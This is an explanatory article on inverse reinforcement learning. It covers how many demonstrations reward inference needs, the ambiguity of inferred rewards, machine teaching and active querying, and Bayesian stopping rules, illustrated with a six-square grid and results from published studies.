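# How many human demonstrations reward inference needs, and what goes wrong when they are few or unrepresentative

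## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate what someone is trying to achieve from recordings of their behaviour, which researchers call demonstrations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or action by how good it is for the task, and a program searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the reward function is unknown and must be inferred from the demonstrations. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses ranging from helicopter aerobatics to predicting taxi routes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) recounts how economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics under the name dynamic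 discrete choice.

Demonstrations take human time, sometimes an expert's, so it is useful to know how few are enough. The choice of demonstrations also matters, because a reward function inferred from a small or unrepresentative set can fit every recording and still produce the wrong behaviour.

### The decision problem and its inverse

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses motorway driving as an example because drivers constantly trade off following distance, speed and a mild preference for one lane. Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could drive but could not confidently write this trade-off down. In their simulator, the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than everything else on the road. The state is the car's lane and the positions of the other cars at one instant. There are five actions, three that steer into one of the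 lanes and two that take the car off the road to the left or right. The dynamics are the probabilities of the next state, given the present state and the action. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. The reward function scores each state using features, which are measured properties such as "in the right lane" or "touching another car". Each feature has a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum: R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

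Drivers care about more than the next tenth of a second, so a good policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards over time, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. This expected sum is the policy's value. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. The value of a single action, Q*(s, a), is the expected sum from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

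Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer is given the states, the actions, the dynamics and some behaviour that is optimal for an unknown reward function, and must find that function. In one version of the problem, the observer knows the demonstrator's entire policy, including what the demonstrator would do in situations that never came up. In the other, which Ng and Russell called more realistic, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories, each a complete record of states and actions.

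### Why infer a reward at all

Behavioural cloning is a simpler use of the same recordings. It trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, without inferring a reward. Its known weakness is that errors compound. Supervised learning assumes that test situations resemble the training data, but a policy's mistakes change which situations come up, as the course notes *Inverse RL* explain. Suppose a cloned driving policy makes an error once in a hundred decisions. Two minutes in Abbeel and Ng's simulator contain 1,200 time steps, so we would expect about a dozen errors, and the first may put the car somewhere the demonstrator never was. The error rate is higher there, so the next error comes sooner and takes the car further from anything in the recording. A remedy called DAgger has the expert give feedback on the states that the learner's own policy visits, which takes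 more of the expert's time.

A reward function can carry over to new situations where a copied policy cannot, because one can compute a new policy from the old reward when the environment changes. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) gives this as a main reason for preferring IRL. Rawat and Rust cite an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A policy from a pure imitation method failed completely, but the robot learned to crawl with a reward that Fu and colleagues had inferred separately from the dynamics. The separation was essential, because a reward that depends on the mechanics of the original body does not transfer either.

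A learner that has inferred the reward can also surpass the demonstrator. Cloning copies the demonstrator's actions, including mistakes, but a search guided by the inferred reward may find better behaviour than any in the recordings. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the contrast as asking "why" an expert acts in a certain way instead of "how".

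Inferring the reward sometimes also takes fewer demonstrations than copying the demonstrator's actions. Abbeel and Ng compared the two on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, of which roughly a tenth carried any reward. With IRL, a few trajectories brought performance close to the demonstrator's. A copying rule that repeated the demonstrator's action on any square the demonstrator had visited, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. Two other copying rules, which applied a single pattern of actions to a whole block, never reached the demonstrator's level. The setup somewhat favoured IRL. The true reward was built as a weighted sum of the features Abbeel and Ng supplied, their algorithm had the exact dynamics, and the first copying rule could not generalise from one square to its neighbour.

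### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is ambiguous because different rewards can explain the same behavior. For example, a driver recorded keeping to the right lane may prefer that lane, want to avoid the cars that happened to be in the middle lane, or want to take the next exit.

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards are possible when the whole policy is known. Relabel the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is action 1. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under that choice and Pₐ for the table under some other action a. Following the demonstrator is then worth V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, with one entry per state. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads on average to more valuable states:

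(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

In the university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the condition in a few lines from the definition of an optimal policy. Any constant reward, including zero in every state, satisfies it whatever the demonstrator did. Multiplying a solution by a positive number, or adding two solutions together, gives another solution. Many rewards therefore remain possible even when the policy is completely known, and more demonstrations from the same environment cannot remove all of the ambiguity.

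Ng and Russell suggested the heuristic of choosing, from the rewards that fit the demonstrations, the one that makes the demonstrated policy beat its rivals by the widest margin. This gives a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But if a real demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, there may be no reward under which the recorded behaviour is both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) raised this objection to a later margin-based method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

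### Feature matching, maximum entropy and Bayesian inference

Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the demonstrator's performance rather than recover the true reward. They summarized each policy by its feature expectations μ, which are the sums of each feature along a trajectory, discounted by a factor γ per step and averaged over trajectories. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w·μ. So if a policy's μ is within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its value is also within ε of the demonstrator's for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the set, and repeats until the margin is below ε. Abbeel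 and Ng proved that m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ) demonstrated trajectories are enough for this to succeed with probability 1 − δ. The requirement depends on the number of features k but not on the number of states, and it quadruples when ε is halved.

Abbeel and Ng also tested the method in a simulated motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and each time they chose, by inspection, a learned policy that resembled the style. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for a careful driver and +0.23 for one who hit as many cars as possible. The fifth driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other traffic, and the weight on collisions was +0.009. Taken literally, this means that a driver who was indifferent to collisions slightly preferred them. Abbeel and Ng guarantee nothing about the weights, and the learned policy crashed about as often as the demonstrator (0.054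 against 0.060 on their measure), so the error is harmless in that simulator. There would be less reason to trust the weights on a different road.

Matching features also leaves a choice open, because many mixtures of policies have the same feature averages. Ziebart and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most spread-out probability distribution over paths that reproduces the demonstrated averages, which adds no preference that the averages do not require. When actions have deterministic outcomes, each path's probability is proportional to exp(θ·f), where f holds the feature totals along the path and θ the reward weights. Equally good routes are therefore equally likely, and better routes are exponentially more likely. To find θ, one raises the weight on a feature when the demonstrators show more of it than the model predicts and lowers it when they show less, until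 the two agree. Ziebart and colleagues fitted such a model to Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using a network of over 300,000 road segments and 22 features such as road type and turns. On trips kept back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72 per cent, so the learned preferences improved the predictions modestly.

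Bayesian IRL represents the ambiguity as a probability distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir start from a prior, which gives each possible reward function a probability before any evidence; one natural prior favours rewards near zero in most states. They multiply the prior by the probability of the demonstrated actions D under each reward function R, then rescale to get the posterior: P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R). There are too many possible reward functions to enumerate, so they use a random walk to sample from the posterior. They proved that the optimal policy for the posterior's average reward minimises expected loss. If the sampled rewards for a state vary widely, the demonstrations have not yet settled its reward. The drawback is the computation needed to check which policy is optimal under each new candidate reward.

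### How much one choice tells

The Bayesian method needs a figure for P(D | R), the probability that a person with reward R would act as recorded. The usual answer is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q*(s, a′)), with the sum running over all available actions a′.

Ramachandran and Amir use α for what most later work calls β, and describe it as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, so a demonstration carries no information about the reward. As β grows, the modeled demonstrator comes closer to never making a mistake. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward.

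The number of demonstrations that seem necessary depends heavily on the assumed β. Suppose a driver can take either of two lanes, and one candidate reward makes the left lane better by 1 while the other makes it worse by 1. The driver goes left. At β = 1, the candidates give that choice probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, so the observation favours the first by 2.7 to 1. At β = 5, it favours the first by 148 to 1. An observer who assumes a high β therefore needs very few demonstrations, but will also treat a single mistake by the driver as strong evidence for the wrong reward.

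This model assigns probabilities to individual actions, whereas Ziebart and colleagues assign them to whole paths. In their example, three routes are equally good, and two of them share their opening stretch. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits evenly at the first junction, so the lone route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. Drivers who used all three routes equally would therefore appear, under the action-by-action model, to prefer the shared stretch.

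### What counts as one demonstration

A "demonstration" may mean a single decision (a state-action pair), a whole trajectory, or a session of someone's working day. Abbeel and Ng's driver supplied one trajectory per driving style, which amounted to two minutes of driving and 1,200 samples. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of driving from 25 taxi drivers in more than 3,000 hours, and split the record into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips and trained on a fifth of the rest, so they inferred the drivers' preferences from about 1,850 trips. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, on Google Maps, used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters.

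Amounts of demonstration data reported in different units can't be converted by arithmetic alone. Samples taken a tenth of a second apart are mostly near-copies, so 1,200 of them provide much less information than 1,200 decisions made in different situations. A taxi driver may pass through dozens of junctions on a trip but make only two or three real choices. Even counts in the same unit aren't directly comparable when one reward function has 22 weights and another has 360 million.

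### Too few, from the wrong places, or misread

More recordings fix only one of the things that can go wrong, which is that an estimate from little data depends heavily on chance. If two minutes of motorway driving contain a single tight squeeze between cars, the estimate of how much the driver minds a small gap rests on that one moment. Another hour of recording on the same road would fix this.

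Recording more hours on the same road provides no evidence about situations that never occur there. Arora and Doshi point out that trajectories typically cover only part of the state space, so a learner must extrapolate to the rest. If someone records drivers only on dry, empty roads, the reward inferred for rain or queues comes from the prior or the choice of features. Fixing this requires recordings from places where those conditions occur.

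The observer's model of the demonstrator can also be wrong. Suppose the driver brakes late because of poor eyesight. The Boltzmann formula assumes that the driver sees every car and chooses with some noise, so an observer using it treats late braking as evidence that the driver likes short gaps. Each further hour of late braking makes the observer more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

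## A six-square grid: how much one demonstration can tell

Two flawless demonstrations of the same task can carry very different amounts of information about the reward. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a grid of six squares:

| goal | grey | white |
|---|---|---|
| white | white | white |

A walker moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time, and the walk ends at the goal. The reward depends only on a square's colour, so the learner has two weights to infer, one per colour. The learner knows the layout and sees recordings of someone who always takes the best route. To keep the arithmetic simple, the weights are treated as penalties, there is no discounting, and only the squares between the start and the goal count.

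### Two walks to the same goal

Suppose the demonstrator starts at bottom right and walks along the bottom row, crossing two white squares. The learner can conclude only two things from this route. Grey's reward is no higher than white's, because the other routes of the same length cross one white square and the grey one. Neither colour's reward is positive, because the demonstrator went to the goal instead of wandering about.

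Now suppose the demonstrator starts at top right. The direct route crosses only the grey square, but the demonstrator goes down, along the bottom row and up again, over three white squares. That detour makes sense only if grey costs at least three times as much as white. (Brown and Niekum use a discount factor of 0.9, which lowers the ratio to 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539, because costs late in a walk count for less.)

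A learner that saw only the first walk may settle on a cost of 1 for white and 2 for grey. These costs fit the recording perfectly, and they give the right move in four of the five squares where a walk can start. From top right, however, the learner crosses the grey square because it expects that route to cost 2 and the detour to cost 3. If grey truly costs 10, the route it takes costs 10, while the detour would have cost 3. A thousand flawless repeats of the first walk would not prevent this mistake, because each repeat rules out the same rewards as the first. A test would reveal the problem only if it started the learner at top right.

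To avoid the mistake, the learner only needs to estimate grey's cost as more than 3. An estimate of 4 would be far from the true cost of 10 but would still produce the right move everywhere.

### Half-spaces and behavioural equivalence

The same reasoning works for any reward built from features, as long as the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Each demonstrated action a in a state s then supplies one part of Ng and Russell's optimality condition. Write μ(s, a) for the feature expectations after taking a in s and following the demonstrator's policy from then on. The weights w must satisfy

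w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every other action b.

From the top-right square, going down gives totals of three white and no grey, while going left gives no white and one grey. The constraint is therefore 3w_white − w_grey ≥ 0. The weights are rewards, so penalties are negative. If white is −1, grey must be −3 or lower.

With two features, every possible reward is a point on a plane, and each constraint keeps the points on one side of a straight line through the origin. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface, and the side the constraint keeps is called a half-space. The rewards that remain possible lie where all the half-spaces overlap. In the grid, the walk from bottom right leaves a wedge of 45 degrees out of 360, and the walk from top right leaves about 18 degrees.

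The set of rewards under which a policy is optimal is its behavioural equivalence class. For the grid, this is the 18-degree wedge, so a learner can infer as much from a single walk from the top right as from the complete policy. Brown and Niekum prove that a learner loses no reward by using any weights in the class, except weights that make every square equally good. The result needs some care at the edges of the wedge. If white squares have zero reward and grey squares have negative reward, the demonstrated policy is optimal, but so is pacing back and forth on the white squares for ever.

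Human demonstrators make mistakes, and these can be informative. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a demonstrator who sometimes takes a worse action reveals a ranking of the actions, whereas a perfect one reveals only the best. Suppose a walker is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and white costs 1. If the walker goes left from the bottom middle square nine times for every time they step up onto grey, the difference in cost must be about 2.2, which puts grey at 3.2. The learner could then infer the detour from top right without having seen it. But this requires many repeats and an accurate value for β.

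### Finding the smallest set that teaches the task

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing the best training set for a learner when the teacher already knows the answer. In IRL, the teacher knows the true reward and wants the fewest demonstrations from which the learner will get an optimal or nearly optimal policy under that reward. Trying every possible set is infeasible, since even 100 candidate demonstrations form 2¹⁰⁰ sets.

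Brown and Niekum made the search manageable by treating it as a set-cover problem. A finite list of half-spaces bounds the behavioural equivalence class, and each candidate demonstration establishes, or "covers", some of them. The teacher looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that covers them all.

Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), first computes the best policy for the true reward and lists all of its half-space constraints. Many of these are redundant. For example, "the penalty for grey is at least three times the penalty for white" makes "the penalty for grey is at least the penalty for white" unnecessary. SCOT uses linear programming to check each constraint in turn, and removes it if the others already imply it. It then generates a walk from every possible start and finds which of the remaining constraints each walk covers. Finally, it repeatedly picks the walk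 that covers the most uncovered constraints, until all are covered. In the six-square grid, only two constraints remain after the redundant ones are removed: the reward for white is zero or less, and the penalty for grey is at least three times the penalty for white. The walk from the top right covers both, so SCOT stops after one demonstration.

This greedy choice is fast but does not always find the smallest set. Brown and Niekum give it an approximation ratio of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, for error-free demonstrations. That ratio describes coverage, so by the time SCOT has picked as many walks as the smallest sufficient set contains, it has covered at least 63 per cent of the constraints. The finished set can be larger than the smallest one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints. Approximation is probably unavoidable in problems of this kind. *Optimally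 Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that the corresponding problem for a simple behavioural-cloning learner is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

An earlier method, from Cakmak and Lopes's *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (2012), measures how much of the space of weights remains possible. It draws random weights, finds the share that satisfy every constraint so far, and adds the demonstration that shrinks that share most. To perform similarly to learners given these chosen demonstrations, learners given demonstrations from random starts needed about 16 times as many on two navigation tasks and 8 times as many on two others.

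The volume method fails when two actions are equally good and the demonstrator shows both. One constraint then requires the first action to be at least as good as the second, and another requires the reverse, so only weights that make the two actions exactly equal remain. With three features, those weights lie on a plane, which has no volume. The method therefore calculates zero uncertainty and stops, even though many rewards on that plane are still possible.

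Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state and the right action to take there.

| How the demonstrations were chosen | State-action pairs | Wrong actions afterwards | Value lost | Time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 s |
| At random | 17.70 | 10.1% | 0.015 | almost none |
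| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.67% | 0.001 | 0.97 s |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.74 | 0.62% | 0.001 | 12.4 s |

The volume method did badly largely because it stopped too early. Comparing SCOT with random choice is more informative, because their two sets of demonstrations are almost the same size and SCOT's led to about a fifteenth as many wrong actions. Random choice still lost little value, so most of its wrong actions must have reduced value only slightly. SCOT cannot replace a demonstrator, since it needs the true reward before it starts, but it is useful as a benchmark for how few demonstrations could have been enough.

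### Letting the learner choose what to ask

A learner without such a teacher can pick a state and ask the demonstrator what to do there. Lopes and colleagues introduced this approach, called active IRL. Their learner samples many rewards from its posterior, works out the policy each implies, and asks about the state where it is most uncertain about the policy, as measured by entropy.

One of their tests also helps explain why an informed teacher needs fewer demonstrations than an active learner. A walker on a line of 21 positions, from −1 to 1, must head for the peak of a hidden curve, which is at 0.15. After six initial examples near the ends, the learner asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, roughly halving the remaining interval each time. A teacher who knew where the peak was could have shown only "go right" at 0.1 and "go left" at 0.2. On a line of a thousand positions, repeated halving would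 take about ten questions, but the teacher would still need only two examples. The learner needs the extra questions to find where the important decisions are, which the teacher already knows.

Active questions help more when one answer reveals more about other states. In a 15-by-15 grid where only the goal's location was unknown, Lopes and colleagues' active learner needed about a third as many samples as random questioning to reach the same error. They found no apparent advantage in a 10-by-10 grid where every square had its own independent reward. Learning about one square there revealed little about what to do in the others. The six-square grid is easy to teach because all the white squares share one weight.

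Uncertainty about an action is also an imperfect guide to what the learner should ask, because some mistakes barely reduce the reward. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) proposes a learner that asks about the state where its current policy might lose the most. For each state, the learner calculates how much its policy would lose under each reward function sampled from the posterior. It then picks the state where the 95th percentile of these losses, known as the value-at-risk, is highest.

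In the six-square grid, suppose the learner has seen the walk from bottom right, guesses that grey costs 2, and considers any cost from 1 to 10 equally likely. Its 95th-percentile loss is 6.55 at top right and zero everywhere else, so it asks for a walk from top right, the one a good teacher would have shown.

Brown and colleagues give the example of a person who shows a robot where to put a vase by placing it in the centre of a table. The person may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup. The robot can generate different arrangements of the table and ask about one where its best guess could be badly wrong. In simulated trials, these risk-based questions led to smaller placement errors than questions about random arrangements. The benefit varied a lot between tasks. On ordinary random grids where the robot asked people to criticise its paths, risk-based questions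 were only slightly better than random ones, which Brown and colleagues attribute to almost every state being informative. On a grid with a barrier, random questioning needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as risk-based questioning to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

Brown and Niekum used SCOT to see how close such strategies come to ideal teaching. On 100 random 10-by-10 grids, the entropy rule ended up no better than random questioning, but the risk-based rule came close to SCOT's sequence. An active learner can therefore gain much of the benefit of ideal teaching, at least in small grids where it knows the features and dynamics.

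*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases in which each of these rules chooses the wrong state for a demonstration. In one case, the learner knows which of two actions is better in the first state but not whether that action is worth 5 or 7, and in the second state it does not know which action is better. The entropy rule picks the first state, where a demonstration cannot change what the learner does. The risk-based rule can pick a starting state when the uncertain decision comes several steps later. A third rule, which requests whole trajectories and favours states where the demonstrator's action is hard to predict, can keep choosing the same uninformative state. In a grid with a "jail" that nobody can leave, every action in the jail is equally good and therefore unpredictable, so the rule chose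 the jail every time and the learner gained no useful information.

Bajgar and colleagues instead choose the question whose answer should reveal most about where the learner's policy is seriously wrong. They prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed, even when the demonstrator is only Boltzmann-rational. The limit is extremely loose. With six squares, four actions, γ = 0.9 and β = 4, it is about five billion demonstrations to keep regret below 0.1 with 90 per cent probability. In practice, a variant of the method met that standard on a 100-square grid within 50 questions, each about a single state.

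### When people mean to teach

People who know that they are teaching could in principle choose informative demonstrations themselves. Cakmak and Lopes tested this with 80 people recruited online, who taught a simulated robot to cross a map. Clicking on a square displayed the best route from there, so they only had to choose where to start. Forty participants were asked only for informative paths, and 5 of them chose an optimal set. The other 40 were told to include every kind of terrain and to start where the alternatives were also good options, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. One task closely resembled the six-square grid, with dark squares that used ten times as much battery. Nobody in the first group found the best start for that task, but four out of ten in the second group did. Some participants had assumed that the longest path would be the most informative.

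People change what they demonstrate when they want to teach, even if they rarely find the best set of demonstrations. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had people walk across a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the walker two points. Half the people just did the task (the "doers"). The others (the "showers") knew that a learner would watch their walk and then apply the lesson to a different grid. The showers went out of their way to step on a variety of safe colours, and some looped back and forth over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the doers. A standard IRL algorithm, which did not model teaching, recovered the tile rewards more accurately from the showers' walks than from the doers'.

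A learner might do better still if it considered the teacher's intention. Brown and Niekum built one that favours rewards under which the demonstrations look optimal and well chosen. For each candidate reward, it compares how informative the actual demonstrations are with how informative a set of the same size chosen by SCOT would be. In a ball-sorting task, it learned faster than ordinary Bayesian IRL. However, SCOT had also chosen the demonstrations, so the learner's assumption that they were well chosen was correct by design.

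The six-square grid shows what can happen when that assumption is wrong. A good teacher who knew that grey cost 10 would have started at top right. A learner that sees the walk from bottom right and believes such a teacher chose it may therefore conclude that grey costs less than three times as much as white. If the demonstrator just happened to be standing at bottom right, the starting square is not evidence for that conclusion, but the learner will still cross the grey square with more confidence than before.

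*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this risk using a robot that must learn whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is not teaching walks on grass or pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees someone walking on the pavement. If it starts from even odds and takes the behaviour literally, it puts the chance that grass is forbidden at two thirds. If it instead assumes the person is teaching, it concludes with certainty that grass is forbidden, and it will be wrong one time in three if the person was not teaching.

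Milli and Dragan proved that a robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching does no better, and may do worse, than a robot that takes a real teacher literally. The proof requires that the robot respond optimally to the kind of person it assumes, and that people's attempts at teaching not make a literal robot perform worse.

They then tested both robots on Ho and colleagues' recordings. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the correct reward slightly, but not statistically significantly, more often than the robot that assumed teaching. Part of the reason may be that only 70 per cent of these people fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. In simulations, this mixture hardly affected the literal robot and reduced the other robot's accuracy to 90 per cent. That was still high enough to beat the literal robot, so the real teachers must have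 differed from the model in other ways too. A model that allowed for a mixture of teaching and ordinary behaviour predicted people's actions much better, but did not make the robot's inferences any more accurate. Milli and Dragan proved more generally that one model of a demonstrator can predict actions better than another and still be worse for inferring the reward behind them.

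## When to stop asking: from a million demonstrations to a handful

One walk across the six-square grid was enough to teach the task, but only someone who already knew the reward could tell. A learner needs another way to decide when it has seen enough. The older approach is to prove in advance that a certain number of demonstrations will be enough, whatever the true reward is. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) calculated how many demonstrations two such proofs require on the same gridworlds. The first proof is by Abbeel and Ng, and the later one is by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire. The figures below are for 95 per cent confidence. Regret is scaled so that the best policy scores 0 and a policy that moves at random scores 1.

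| Demonstrations required by | Regret below 0.5 | Regret below 0.2 | Regret below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's proof | 64,963 | 406,014 | 1,624,056 |
| Syed and Schapire's proof | 146,166 | 913,532 | 3,654,126 |

Trinh and colleagues proposed a rule that lets the learner determine when it has enough demonstrations. On a 5-by-5 grid, the learner needed five or six to establish with confidence that its regret was close to zero.

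### Where the millions come from

Abbeel and Ng's method works from the demonstrator's feature averages, so the number of demonstrations depends on how quickly those averages settle. Suppose each feature lies between 0 and 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, its discounted total along one trajectory lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 20. The average over m recorded trajectories will differ from the true average by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error larger than τ, using only the number of trajectories and the width of that range:

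P(error > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mτ²(1 − γ)²).

Each of the k features has an average that could be off by more than τ. The union bound adds up the probabilities of these errors, so the chance of at least one is at most 2k exp(−2mτ²(1 − γ)²). Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, and solving for m gives m = ln(2k/δ) / (2τ²(1 − γ)²).

The last step is to choose τ. Abbeel and Ng allow half of the permitted loss ε for errors in the averages and the other half for the mismatch that remains when their algorithm stops. Errors of size τ in k features add up to a distance of at most τ√k, so τ must be ε/(2√k). Substituting this gives their formula, m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

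Halving the permitted loss quadruples the number of demonstrations required, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent would add only about a third. Syed and Schapire's formula has 18 where Abbeel and Ng's has 2k, so it requires fewer demonstrations only when there are more than nine features, and these gridworlds have four.

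The table probably overstates how many demonstrations both formulas require. Their ε is a loss in raw reward units, but entering the normalised thresholds instead reproduces the published figures exactly. If a random policy loses 10 in raw units, a normalised regret of 0.1 is a raw loss of 1, and Abbeel and Ng's requirement falls to 16,241. If the random policy lost 20, the largest loss possible under their assumptions with one feature per square, the requirement would be about 4,060.

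Even 4,060 trajectories seems too many for a grid of 25 squares, where a flawless demonstrator could show the right action in every square. The formula gives such a large number because it uses very little of what the learner knows. Hoeffding's inequality allows for feature totals that jump between 0 and 20 from one trajectory to the next. If the demonstrator always starts in the same place and takes the same route through a deterministic world, the first recording gives the exact averages, but the formula still returns the same number. The guarantee also covers every possible set of weights, including those the demonstrator's actions have already ruled out.

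Feature totals can be misleading, as Brown and Niekum (2017) show in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated one 100-step demonstration of simulated driving in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything. They then ranked three policies by the largest loss that any reward weights could produce, given the difference between each policy's feature totals and the demonstration's. A safe policy that preferred the right lane ranked last, behind one that ignored other cars and one that tried to hit them. A car is always in some lane but rarely in a collision, so the safe policy's different lane habits counted for more than the other policies' crashes. A bound that took the demonstrator's actions into account ranked all three correctly.

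On Brown and Niekum's 9-by-9 grids, no policy can lose more than 10 in raw units. With one demonstration, Syed and Schapire's formula gives an upper limit of about 143, which rules out no possible loss. The limit from Brown and Niekum's Bayesian method averaged 0.94, and the formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to match it.

### A stopping rule based on sampled rewards

Trinh and colleagues turned this Bayesian limit into a stopping rule. After each demonstration, the learner updates its posterior over reward functions and draws a large sample from it. It finds the best policy for the most probable reward, which is the policy it would use if it stopped now. It then calculates how badly that policy would do if each sampled reward were the true one.

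The measure is normalised regret. For a sampled reward R, it is

(V\* − V_learner) / (V\* − V_random),

where V\* is the value of the best policy under R, and the other two terms are the values of the learner's policy and of a policy that picks actions at random. If the three values are 10, 9 and 5, the regret is 1/5, or 0.2. Doubling every reward doubles the raw loss but leaves the normalised regret at 0.2, so a person can set a threshold without knowing the scale of the reward.

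A small fraction can still be a serious loss if random behaviour is terrible. Suppose a random driver crashes 50 times an hour, the best driver never does, and crashes account for nearly all the difference in value. A policy with a regret of 0.1 could then crash about five times an hour.

The learner now has one regret figure per sampled reward. It sorts these from lowest to highest to estimate the value-at-risk, for example the 95th percentile. With 1,000 samples, the 950th figure estimates this percentile, but the sample may by chance contain too few bad cases, so the learner uses a higher figure. The number of samples that fall below the true 95th percentile follows a binomial distribution, which the learner uses to calculate how much further up the list to go. For 95 per cent confidence, it uses the 961st figure out of 1,000, or the 99th out of 100. If this figure is below the threshold,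 the learner stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration and repeats the calculation.

In the six-square grid, a learner that has seen only the walk from bottom right would keep asking for demonstrations, because its move at top right would be a serious mistake under many of the remaining rewards. Once it has also seen the walk from top right, it would stop, because every remaining reward leads to the same moves.

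A learner that cannot ask for more demonstrations can use the same calculation to choose a more cautious policy. Brown and Niekum started from the best policy for the most likely reward and changed one action at a time, as long as each change lowered the 99th percentile of the loss. After one demonstration, which showed only that red squares were worse than white ones, the resulting policy avoided red. In the six-square grid, where the penalty for grey could be anywhere from 1 to 10, the detour from top right is the more cautious choice because its 95th-percentile loss is 1.55, against 6.55 for crossing grey.

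Trinh and colleagues also tried a version for robots that already have a working policy. The learner stops asking for demonstrations when it is confident of beating that policy by a chosen percentage. This worked well in their simulations, but the percentage depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If the old policy's value is close to zero, even a trivial improvement is a large percentage.

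### Tests in simulation

On the 5-by-5 grid, each square had one of four features, and each demonstration showed the right action for one square. After one or two demonstrations the limits on regret were high, as they should be. By five or six they were close to zero, and the true regret was almost always below the limit. Five or six is a fifth to a quarter of the 25 squares, so the saving over showing the right action in every square is much smaller than the comparison with a million suggests.

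The main tests used larger sets of random problems in four environments. In two, a gridworld and a driving task, the learner had to be shown the right action for roughly two thirds of all states before it stopped. In the other two, a lunar landing game and a task in which a robot must avoid a pit of lava, each demonstration was a whole trajectory, and about six were enough.

Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones. A convergence rule stops when the learner's policy has not changed for a set number of demonstrations. A validation rule sets aside one in every few demonstrations and stops when the learner's policy predicts every action in those set aside. Both can fail when demonstrations are repetitive. A learner that repeatedly saw the bottom-right walk in the six-square grid would satisfy either rule and still make the wrong move at top right.

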